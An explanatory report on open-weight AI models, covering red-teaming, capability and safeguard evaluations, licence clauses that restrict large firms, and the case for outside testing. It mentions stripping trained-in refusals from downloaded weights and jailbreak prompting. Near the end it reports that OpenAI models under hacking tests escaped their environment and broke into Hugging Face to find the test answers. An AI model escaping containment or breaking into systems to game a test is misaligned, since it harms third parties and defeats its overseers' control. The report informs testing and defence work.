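# Outside red-teaming of open-weight AI models, and licence terms that restrict the largest technology firms

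## Open weights, red-teaming and model licences

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site. With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the parameters on servers it controls and offers users access to the model.

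The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so outsiders can test it for dangerous abilities without asking the developer. The download comes with a licence, and some licences set special terms for very large companies.

### What a download allows

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses in the long chain of arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs on a vast body of examples. When training stops, the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

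Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, look inside it, train it further and keep it for good. Some models fit on a phone, but the largest need a lot of hardware, and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, describes K3 as impractical to run locally. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used cloud servers with data-centre chips to examine the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). People without such machines can rent a model from a third party. Seven providers were already offering K3 when Willison wrote about its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

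Looking inside a model means recording the intermediate numbers it produces as it works through a prompt, which helps researchers study why it gave a particular answer. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a modest amount of new data, which changes its weights. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list minority languages and medical note-taking among the uses of fine-tuning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A downloaded copy also stays the same, because the provider can neither change nor withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, counts this among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A tester can therefore repeat a March experiment in November on exactly the same model.

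Hosted access gives users much less control than open weights do. The developer keeps the weights, and customers send prompts to its servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the developers keep the altered weights. The developer can monitor the traffic, ban users, and change or retire the model.

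A company that hosts its own model can withdraw a faulty version. After an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. A company's control over a hosted model can also hinder outside testers. Access to Anthropic's hosted model Mythos stopped in June 2026, and SecureWorld's *Alert* named its patchy availability as an obstacle for outside researchers who wanted to compare it with GLM-5.2.

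### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers protect a model against harmful requests in two places. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that is trained into the weights, so a model that has it will usually decline to write ransomware wherever it runs. A system-level safeguard is separate software that a host runs around the model, such as a classifier that blocks prompts about making pathogens or a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. This software is not included when someone downloads the weights. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2, can guard its own hosted service this way, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that the protection ends once someone runs the weights elsewhere.

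Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes this practice as useful because the filter guards against accidents and unskilled misuse, and honest companies can build it into their products. But anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can switch off the filter and remove the refusals trained into the model.

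### Red-teaming and the two kinds of evaluation

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers then took it from them. In AI, red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model show harmful abilities or behaviour, in order to measure and report them.

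Much red-teaming consists of writing prompts. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, with challenges such as getting a model to output a fake credit card number. A prompt that gets past a model's restrictions is called a "jailbreak". CSET argues that prompting alone is a limited form of red-teaming, since real attackers also steal models or tamper with their training data, and that red-teaming is only one phase of proper testing.

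Outsiders with hosted access to a model are mostly limited to prompting it. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model on harmful examples or edit out its refusals, then test what it will do.

Testers also measure different things. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do on a dangerous task, after testers have reduced its refusals as far as the test allows. A safeguard evaluation measures how often the model, as released, refuses or blocks harmful requests. For example, testers might suppress the refusals of an imaginary model called Heron and find that it solves 45 of 50 practice hacking problems. They might then send the released version 100 plainly criminal requests and find that it refuses 8. Heron would score high on capability and low on safeguards, because it can help a criminal and seldom refuses to. If it had solved only 2 of the hacking problems,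 its low refusal rate would be much less worrying.

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed American models shows what the distinction means in practice. CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities in hacking, software and science using versions with the system-level safeguards disabled, which the public does not get. It then tested their safeguards using the public configuration, including its filters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them without extra filters in both parts, because that is how a self-hosting user would have them. It left every model's trained-in refusals in place throughout, so the capability scores may understate what each model could do.

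### What a licence does

A licence is a legal text in which the owner of a work permits others to use it under set conditions. Many open-weight models carry a standard software licence. The short MIT License (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*) allows "any person" who obtains a copy of the software to use, modify, distribute and sell it, provided that copies keep the copyright and permission notices. The longer Apache License 2.0 grants patent rights as well as copyright, excludes trademarks, and has termination provisions for a licensee who starts a patent suit over the software, according to a law firm's summary (BananaIP, *Apache License, Version 2.0*, 2008). Both licences grant the same rights to individuals and to the largest companies.

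A custom licence is one that a developer writes for its own models, with whatever restrictions it chooses, such as limits on commercial use, use in certain countries or use for certain purposes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) opens with the MIT wording, then requires some large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement. Terms like this depend on a size threshold, a number of users or amount of revenue above which the licence withholds rights or adds duties. They often also need definitions of "Model as a Service", which means selling others access to run or fine-tune a model, usually through an API, and "affiliate", which means a company tied to the licensee by ownership or control. An affiliate's revenue or users may count towards the threshold, which stops a large firm from avoiding the limit by using a small subsidiary.

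Developers often change their licence terms from one release to the next, and sometimes set different terms within a release. RedMonk notes that Moonshot's licence grew stricter between Kimi K2 and K3. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under an Apache licence but kept commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, so what "Qwen" permits depends on the exact model.

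Some developers attach an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses, to the licence. A company that hosts a model can enforce the policy by cutting off users who break it. Once people have the weights on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do with them, and its main remedy is to sue the offenders it hears about. Even that remedy is uncertain because, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights, and the standard open source licences rest on copyright.

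These lists can also prohibit honest testing. Someone who asks a model for malware to see whether it complies may technically be breaking the rules. A safe harbour is meant to remove that worry. It is a promise not to sue or cut off researchers who test in good faith and report what they find.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open source licences and publishes a definition of open source AI, reserves the term "open source" for work that everyone may use, study, modify and share without asking permission. People often apply the term to any downloadable model, but an open-weight model can fall short of the OSI's standard because its licence restricts what people may do or because the developer publishes only the weights.

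Weights alone leave out the training data and the code that prepared the data and trained the model, according to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Without these, a researcher can examine the weights but cannot trace how training produced them. OSI contrasts this with Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 released the full training data and snapshots from the course of training, so researchers could add new information to the data and watch the model memorise or forget it. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that OSI's definition requires.

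In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed a set of labels to make the vocabulary more consistent. "Open Weights AI" comes with its weights and the code needed to run it, under an open source licence. If the licence restricts use, the model is "Weights Available AI" instead, which is the label Kimi K3 would get. "Open Source AI" must also come with its training code, and with the full training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

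Ordinary usage is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model open-weight if the public can download its weights, which includes restricted models such as Llama. K3 is open-weight by this definition, and Moonshot describes it that way. Willison gives the company credit for never claiming that the licence is open source.

### The testers and the large firms

An outside tester is any person or organisation that tests a model it did not build. Outside testers include academics, security firms, non-profits such as FAR.AI, and government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. Rival developers also test each other's models, and they have skilled staff and plenty of computing power.

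The large firms that matter for licences are consumer platforms, cloud hosts and rival model developers. A consumer platform such as Meta could offer another company's free model to a very large audience. A cloud host such as Amazon could sell access to the model without sharing the revenue with the company that paid to train it. A rival such as OpenAI could use the model to improve its own products. Google is all three. Some of these companies are also serious testers of AI systems, and CSET describes red-teaming by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A licence term aimed at a company as a competitor may therefore also restrict its security researchers.

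Open weights became a political dispute in July 2026. Less than a week after K3 came out, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. By RedMonk's count, 235 companies soon signed a letter against restricting open models. According to Mozilla, the US government did not go through with the ban.

Two narrower questions remain. The first is whether outside testing is a good reason to release weights. That depends on whether outsiders find dangers that the developer missed or kept quiet about, and on what anyone can do with such a finding once copies of the weights are in circulation. The second is whether licences should treat the largest firms differently. A developer may need protection from companies that could profit from its work, but excluding them has disadvantages for other people, who may lose the testing that these firms would have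 done.

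## Licence clauses that single out large firms

Meta put a clause on company size into the Llama 2 licence in July 2023, and at least six other developers have since written their own: Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Mistral and Z.ai. The threshold is a number of users in some clauses and an amount of revenue in others, and it may apply to a whole corporate group or only to the product that contains the model. A company above the threshold may only have to display the model's name, or it may have no right to use the model.

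The table gives every revenue threshold as a yearly figure. Kimi K2 and Devstral 2 have monthly limits, multiplied here by twelve.

| Model | Whose size counts | Threshold | Period | What the licence withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | All products of the licensee and its affiliates | 700 million monthly users | Once, for June 2023 | All rights, unless Meta grants a licence |
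| Llama 4 (April 2025) | All products of the licensee and its affiliates | 700 million monthly users | Once, for March 2025 | All rights, unless Meta grants a licence |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Each commercial product that uses the model | 100 million monthly users, or about $240 million | Every month | Nothing, but the product must display "Kimi K2" |
| Devstral 2 (December 2025) | The user's company or employer, worldwide | About $240 million | The preceding month | All rights |
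| MiniMax M3 (2026) | The commercial products that use the model | $20 million | Yearly revenue | Commercial use, until MiniMax authorises it |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Licensee and affiliates, if any of them sells Model as a Service | $20 million | Any 12 consecutive months | Commercial use, until the company signs an agreement with Moonshot (internal use exempt) |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (August 2026) | Businesses that sell Model as a Service or an "AI work assistant" | $50 million | Any 12 consecutive months | Commercial use, until Alibaba grants a licence (internal use exempt) |
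| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Licensee and affiliates, if any of them sells Model as a Service | $10 billion | Any 12 consecutive months | Commercial use, until the company passes Z.ai's security review |

Four of these licences set a threshold of $20 million, which is monthly for Kimi K2 and Devstral 2 and yearly for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's threshold is 500 times Kimi K3's. Only the Llama and GLM-5.3 thresholds are high enough to exempt all but the very largest companies. A hosting firm with revenue of $25 million a year is far smaller than a technology giant, but it has to negotiate with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3.

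### Meta's count of monthly users

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, unless the products of the licensee and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out. A company above that threshold must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse for any reason. Until Meta grants one, the company has no rights under the agreement, whether for research or for commercial products.

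The 700 million limit applies only to a company's user count for June 2023, the month before Llama 2 came out. A company that passed the limit in 2024 can keep using Llama 2, but one that had 710 million users in June 2023 still needs permission even if it later lost half of them. When the licence appeared, Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, looked at which of Meta's social media rivals were over the limit. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier that year, one forecast put TikTok at 834 million, and the Chinese app WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016.

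Two details make the clause less restrictive. An employer becomes the licensee if an employee accepts the licence on its behalf, but an employee who accepts it personally is the licensee. The clause also does not apply to anyone who receives Llama from another licensee inside a finished end-user product, so a company with a billion users could buy a transcription app that contains Llama 2.

Meta kept the clause in later licences, including the one for Llama 3.2. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) repeats it with the same user threshold. Each licence refers to its own model's release date, so the relevant month for Llama 4 is March 2025. A company that passed the threshold between June 2023 and March 2025 can use Llama 2 without asking but needs permission to use Llama 4. The Llama 4 licence also requires companies of any size to display "Built with Llama" if they distribute the model or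 a product containing it.

Two Chinese developers set a lower threshold, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a guide by the company IntuitionLabs. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires a separate licence once a product or service has more than 100 million monthly users. Tencent used the same number for Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025 but, like Meta, counted users across all of a company's products in the month before release. Alibaba's licence sets no such date, so a product that passes the threshold later also needs a separate licence.

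### Revenue of the product, revenue of the company

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is the mildest in the table. Its text, listed in the public catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the ordinary MIT License with one sentence added. That sentence requires a commercial product that uses the model to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A company using the model keeps every right the MIT License gives, however large it becomes. Moonshot used the same sentence for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, with the name updated. MiniMax's M2 licence also required only a display of the name, according to IntuitionLabs, with a revenue threshold of $30 million in annual recurring revenue.

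These clauses measure the product, which is harder when the model is one feature among many than when it is the whole product. If a supermarket's shopping app uses Kimi K2 to suggest recipes, the app may take $20 million of orders in a week while the recipe feature earns nothing directly. The wording "commercial products or services" seems to refer to the app as a whole, but the licence does not specify how to count revenue.

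The French company Mistral instead based its restriction on a company's total revenue. It released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under a licence that it also called "modified MIT", though the modification is much harsher than Moonshot's. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, quotes the clause, which removes all rights from anyone whose company or employer had worldwide consolidated revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. The clause applies regardless of what the company does or whether the model earns it any money, so a supermarket chain, a hospital group and a cloud host are all excluded if their revenue is high enough.

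Devstral's clause is unusually broad in two ways. It refers to the revenue of a person's employer, whether or not the person is acting for that employer. Read literally, it stops an engineer at a large bank from trying the model in their own time, which Llama's definition of a licensee would allow. It also covers modified versions and combined works, including those from third parties, so a large company cannot avoid the clause by using somebody else's fine-tuned copy.

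A monthly test is also stricter than the yearly conversion in the table suggests. A toy company that earns $12 million in each of eleven months and $25 million in December has yearly revenue of $157 million, well below $240 million, but it has no right to use Devstral 2 in January. The clause no longer applies in February, because January's revenue was back at $12 million.

The basic grant in the licence for MiniMax M3 covers only non-commercial purposes. Commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation, and must also write to MiniMax. If the products that use the model earn $20 million a year or less, a single email giving notice is enough. Above $20 million, they need MiniMax's written authorisation in advance.

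The M3 licence is the only 2026 licence in the table whose full text defines commercial use. The definition covers any use primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment, and the examples include selling a service that relies on the model and deploying a fine-tuned version for profit. The M3 licence is still less restrictive than that of MiniMax's earlier M2.7, which prohibited all commercial use without written authorisation, whatever the user's revenue.

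### How Kimi K3 defines a hosting business

With Kimi K3, Moonshot AI replaced the single-sentence clause in K2's licence with a test of what kind of business the licensee is in. The test centres on "Model as a Service", which Moonshot defines as letting a third party run or fine-tune a language model and "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A customer who pays per request to use K3 chooses the prompts and settings, and a customer who fine-tunes it chooses the training data.

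The definition leaves out two kinds of service:

- End-user products in which the model works only inside particular features or "harnesses", meaning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. An accounting program that uses K3 to sort receipts would be one.
- Services that merely pass requests on to models hosted by others. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' prompts to whichever host they choose, appears to fit this description.

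A licensee needs an agreement with Moonshot if it or one of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from every source counts, so a telecoms company that starts a small hosting service can meet the revenue condition through its phone business alone. Taken at face value, "any 12 consecutive months" also covers a company that had revenue of $30 million in 2021 and $5 million a year since.

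A company can be in the Model as a Service business without hosting K3. The definition refers to language models in general, so a developer that sells API access only to its own model qualifies. If the developer also meets the other condition, it needs Moonshot's agreement to use K3 for any commercial purpose, including inside a photo-editing app. A far larger company with no hosting business could offer the same app without an agreement, so the exclusion for end-user products helps companies that make only those products.

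Chatbots are hard to classify under the licence, which gives no examples that would settle the question. A user of a general-purpose assistant decides what goes into the model, which looks like meaningful control over the inputs. But an assistant is also an end-user product, and its developer could argue that the chat window is a harness.

The K3 licence keeps K2's requirement to display the model's name, with the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue for the product. A giant retailer with no hosting business would therefore have only one obligation to Moonshot, which is to display "Kimi K3" on any product that reaches either threshold.

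Clause 4 exempts two kinds of use from both the agreement and the naming duty. One is internal use, defined as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. Even the largest cloud company can therefore run K3 to review its own code without asking permission. A summary that K3 writes for the legal department, however, is no longer internal use if it is sent to a client. How this applies to a security team that wants to publish test results depends partly on the meaning of "commercial purpose", which the K3 licence does not define.

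The other exemption covers K3 accessed through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". A large company that buys access this way can build a commercial product on K3 without a separate agreement. Hosts that want to serve the model themselves must reach an agreement with Moonshot, and Open Source For You reports that such deals involve a revenue share of up to 30%.

### Alibaba's addition and Z.ai's security review

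Alibaba took a similar approach with Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, its largest open-weight model, which its model team, Qwen, released on 12 August 2026. The threshold is $50 million over any consecutive 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Businesses above it need a separate licence if they provide Model as a Service or sell an "AI work assistant", but internal use is exempt.

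Summaries of this clause differ on whose revenue counts. eWeek refers to the aggregate revenue of the business. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the clause as covering hosting services and coding assistants that themselves bring in more than $50 million a year. Vercel, which offers the model to its customers, mentions only model providers that earn more than that amount. The difference could determine whether the clause applies to a large software company whose coding assistant earns little. eWeek's version is more likely because it matches how Moonshot and Z.ai wrote their clauses. The DeepLearning.AI article adds that the licence has a naming requirement with the same thresholds as Kimi K2's.

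A related Alibaba licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, shows what the company means by a work assistant. The licence covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller preview model, and a user posted its text on Qwen's page for the model. It defines an AI work assistant as a standalone product designed mainly for coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The definition excludes translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside products with another main purpose.

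The Flash-Next licence requires some companies to get a separate licence regardless of their revenue. Any company that hosts models or sells a work assistant, or has an affiliate that does, needs Alibaba's permission before using Flash-Next commercially. The licence's definition of Model as a Service excludes relaying requests but, unlike Moonshot's, does not exclude models embedded in end-user products. A start-up that makes a coding assistant could therefore use the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship freely until its revenue reached $50 million, but would need a licence for the much smaller preview model from its first sale.

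Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. Its earlier models, up to GLM-5.2, had carried the plain MIT License. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology company noze, the new licence follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. Its definition of Model as a Service is in substance the same as Moonshot's, including the exclusions for embedded features and relayed requests. As in Moonshot's licence, the condition applies when a group includes a hosting business and its combined revenue over any 12 consecutive months exceeds a set amount. Z.ai set that amount at $10 billion, so the hosts it covers are companies on the scale of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba.

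The requirement also differs. Instead of signing a commercial agreement, the company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The clause, reproduced in Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026), leaves the scope and method of the review to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI" and sets no deadline or criteria for passing. A rejected company could argue in court over the word "reasonably", whereas Meta's "sole discretion" leaves it very little to argue about. Still, a cloud host that wants to offer GLM-5.3 must let a competitor decide what to examine.

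The review requirement applies to a model whose hacking skills worried people, including its developer. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI. But the requirement addresses that worry only loosely, because a hosting company with $9 billion in revenue, or anyone smaller, can serve GLM-5.3 to the public without a review. In addition, noze's account does not mention an exemption for internal use like the one in Kimi K3's clause 4. Without one, a large cloud company would need the review even to use GLM-5.3 commercially within its own business.

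### The undefined word "affiliates"

The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 clauses rely on the term "affiliates" for both the hosting business and the revenue, but neither licence defines it. Meta's Llama licences and the Qwen Community License also use the term without defining it.

Suppose a game studio with $2 million in yearly revenue wants to use K3 to write lines for its characters. If the studio is independent, it needs no agreement with Moonshot, because it has never hosted a model. But if it belongs to a group whose cloud division sells model access, the group meets both conditions, and the studio needs an agreement before it can sell a game that includes K3. It could avoid this by buying access from Moonshot or a certified partner, but then it would not run the weights itself.

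Ownership is clear in that example, but part-ownership is harder to judge. A hosting start-up might earn $3 million a year and have sold 30% of its shares to a large cloud company. Many commercial contracts define an affiliate by control, often meaning more than half of the votes. Under that definition, only the start-up's own revenue counts, and it is well under the $20 million threshold. If a 30% stake is enough, the cloud company's revenue also counts and puts the start-up over the threshold. The same problem arises when a venture fund holds large stakes in twenty small companies, which may or may not be affiliates of one another.

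It is also uncertain which country's law would determine who counts as an affiliate. Llama's licences specify California law and courts. The Kimi K3 licence names no governing law, so a court would have to decide which law applies before it could say who an affiliate is. GLM-5.3's licence exists in English and Chinese, and Brand and Lambert point out that the Chinese version uses 关联方, a term for affiliated parties that Chinese law defines. The two versions could therefore cover different companies. Brand and Lambert, who say they are not lawyers, think the uncertainty will put some companies off using the model.

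Devstral 2's licence refers to "global consolidated" revenue instead of using the word "affiliates". Consolidated revenue is an accounting term for the combined revenue of a company and the subsidiaries it controls. This is more precise, but a subsidiary's own accounts do not include its parent's revenue, so a small subsidiary could argue that only its own figure matters. The other licences close this loophole by including "affiliates".

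### American developers move to standard licences

In mid-2025, Chinese developers had simpler licences than Meta and Google. DeepSeek had used custom terms for its V3 model but then released R1 under the MIT License. Brand and Lambert credit that decision with leading many other developers, especially Chinese ones, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during the year. When Willison reviewed the strong Chinese releases of July 2025, all of the Qwen models were under Apache 2.0 and the Z.ai models were under MIT. Kimi K2, with its naming duty, was the only exception. Meta still had its 700-million-user clause, and Google released its Gemma models under a custom licence.

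By September 2026 the positions had largely reversed. Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta had switched to Apache 2.0, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai had written more restrictive terms for their leading models. According to IntuitionLabs, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is under OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, designed OpenMDW as a permissive licence that covers an AI model's weights, code, data and documentation in a single text. It has no company-size threshold.

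Competition is a plausible reason for Meta's change. Willison had argued in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because developers could now choose Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen, and its restrictions were just enough to turn them away when the choice was close. Chinese developers now face the same pressure, though their best models give them more freedom to set terms.

The division between countries is not clean. Motif Technologies released Motif-3 under the MIT License in 2026. Several developers with restrictive licences also release a smaller model under a permissive one. Mistral put Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0 on the day it released Devstral 2, Alibaba did the same with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT License. By 2 September, noze had counted about 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the full GLM-5.3.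 The licence probably explains little of that gap, because Flash has fewer than half the parameters and is much cheaper to run, and because the clause on the full model affects almost nobody who downloads from a public website.

Meta's switch to Apache 2.0 for new models does not change the licence on older ones. IntuitionLabs, which checked the terms on 5 September 2026, still listed Llama 4 under Meta's community licence. A company that had more than 700 million users in March 2025 still needs Meta's permission to run Llama 4, though it can use Meta's newer Apache-licensed models without asking.

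## The case for outside testing as a reason to release weights

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing a model can make it safer, because outsiders who have the weights can find dangers that the developer missed, and defenders can act on what they find. Much of the American technology industry made this argument to the US government in an open letter in July 2026, when the government was considering restrictions on Chinese models.

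### One letter on two websites

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) are copies of a single letter, dated 24 July 2026, which some people call Nvidia's and others Microsoft's. The text is identical, but Nvidia hosts the launch version with 25 signatures, and Microsoft's copy has a later list of more than 200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the letter's public face by sharing it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

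Most of the letter is about the economic benefits of cheaper access, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They write that open weights let a broad community examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and they name red-teaming among the benefits. They also admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them.

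OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first 25 signatories. Constantin described them as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown on open models. The Chinese business site Huxiu offered a similar explanation in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), pointing to the letter's advice to save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. OpenAI signed within about a day, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, listed it among 32 signatories on 25 July in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google joined the same weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic is not on Microsoft's later list and published its own position instead.

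The number of signatures is weak evidence that the safety argument is right. As Axios points out, Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. Huxiu noted that the first 25 signatories included a lobbying group, the American Innovators Network, and the two investment firms that led its founding. The letter cites no examples of dangers that outside testers found. It does not discuss licences either, although two of the first signatories, Meta and Mistral, had released models that the largest firms could not freely use.

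On 27 July Nvidia launched a separate project, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build shared security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* names more than 100 partners, including Microsoft and Amazon but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. It calls for companies and governments to fund shared red-teaming tools and attack simulators. A third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out the next day, signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies. Willison describes its main concern as the speed of automated AI research.

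### From more testers to better defences

The safety argument appears in more detail in Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.ai has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the framework also discusses the risks at length. Put together with the letter, it gives an argument in five steps:

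1. More people can test the model, including academics, regulators and companies that build on it.
2. They do not need the developer's agreement, and the developer cannot cut them off.
3. They can look inside the model and retrain it, as an attacker might.
4. Other teams can repeat the test on the same fixed copy.
5. Defenders can use the findings, and the model itself, to protect the systems that attackers would target.

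Testers need the weights least for the first step, sending prompts, because anyone with an account can do that on a hosted model. The DEF CON event of 2023 showed that thousands of people will do so if someone organises it. Releasing the weights mainly increases the number of people who can run deeper tests. That number is still limited for the largest models, because few academic groups have the hardware to run them, let alone retrain them.

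A download has its clearest advantage at the second step. Outside access to leading closed models depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and testers often get only a short period before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which two outside testers, UK AISI and Apollo, had for less than a week. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

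A contract or a law could guarantee testers more time, but even a willing developer may have to withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Any outside test then running on those models through ordinary customer access would have stopped that day. A government can ban the use of downloaded weights too, but it cannot switch off the copies. (A licence may still forbid some tests, even if the developer has no technical way to prevent them.)

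Looking inside a model is valuable because prompting covers only a tiny share of what the model might do. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But the model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. A tester who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely the dangerous answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues place reading probabilities in the middle of three levels of access. The lowest is prompting, and the highest lets testers see and change the model's internal numbers and retrain it however they like.

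All of this is possible without releasing the weights. Developers can offer many of these tools through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers, or invite testers to work on site. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that serious audits need deep access and described secure ways to provide it. Developers rarely give testers that much access, partly because a tester with enough of it could reconstruct parts of the model.

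Good hosted access can also give testers things that a download usually lacks, such as the developer's filters, a version trained without refusals and details of the training data. Anthropic reports that outside and internal teams spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Testers with only the weights could not have examined the system-level ones.

Tests on hosted models are often hard to repeat reliably. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes providers that switch to weaker or compressed versions without telling anyone when their servers are busy, and updates that invalidate earlier results. A hosting company could solve most of this by freezing a version and keeping it available to researchers. The researchers would have to trust that the version hadn't changed, whereas two teams that have downloaded the weights can compare their files. Even then, differences in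 settings or in the software around the model can change a result.

Defenders do not always need the weights for the last step either. A bank can act on a published warning about a model it has never downloaded. But some defensive work requires a capable model that will handle attack material, preferably on the defender's own machines, and supporters cite a recent example.

### The Hugging Face incident

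On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with reduced refusals, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models through their APIs. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. With AI agents, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned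 never left the company's systems.

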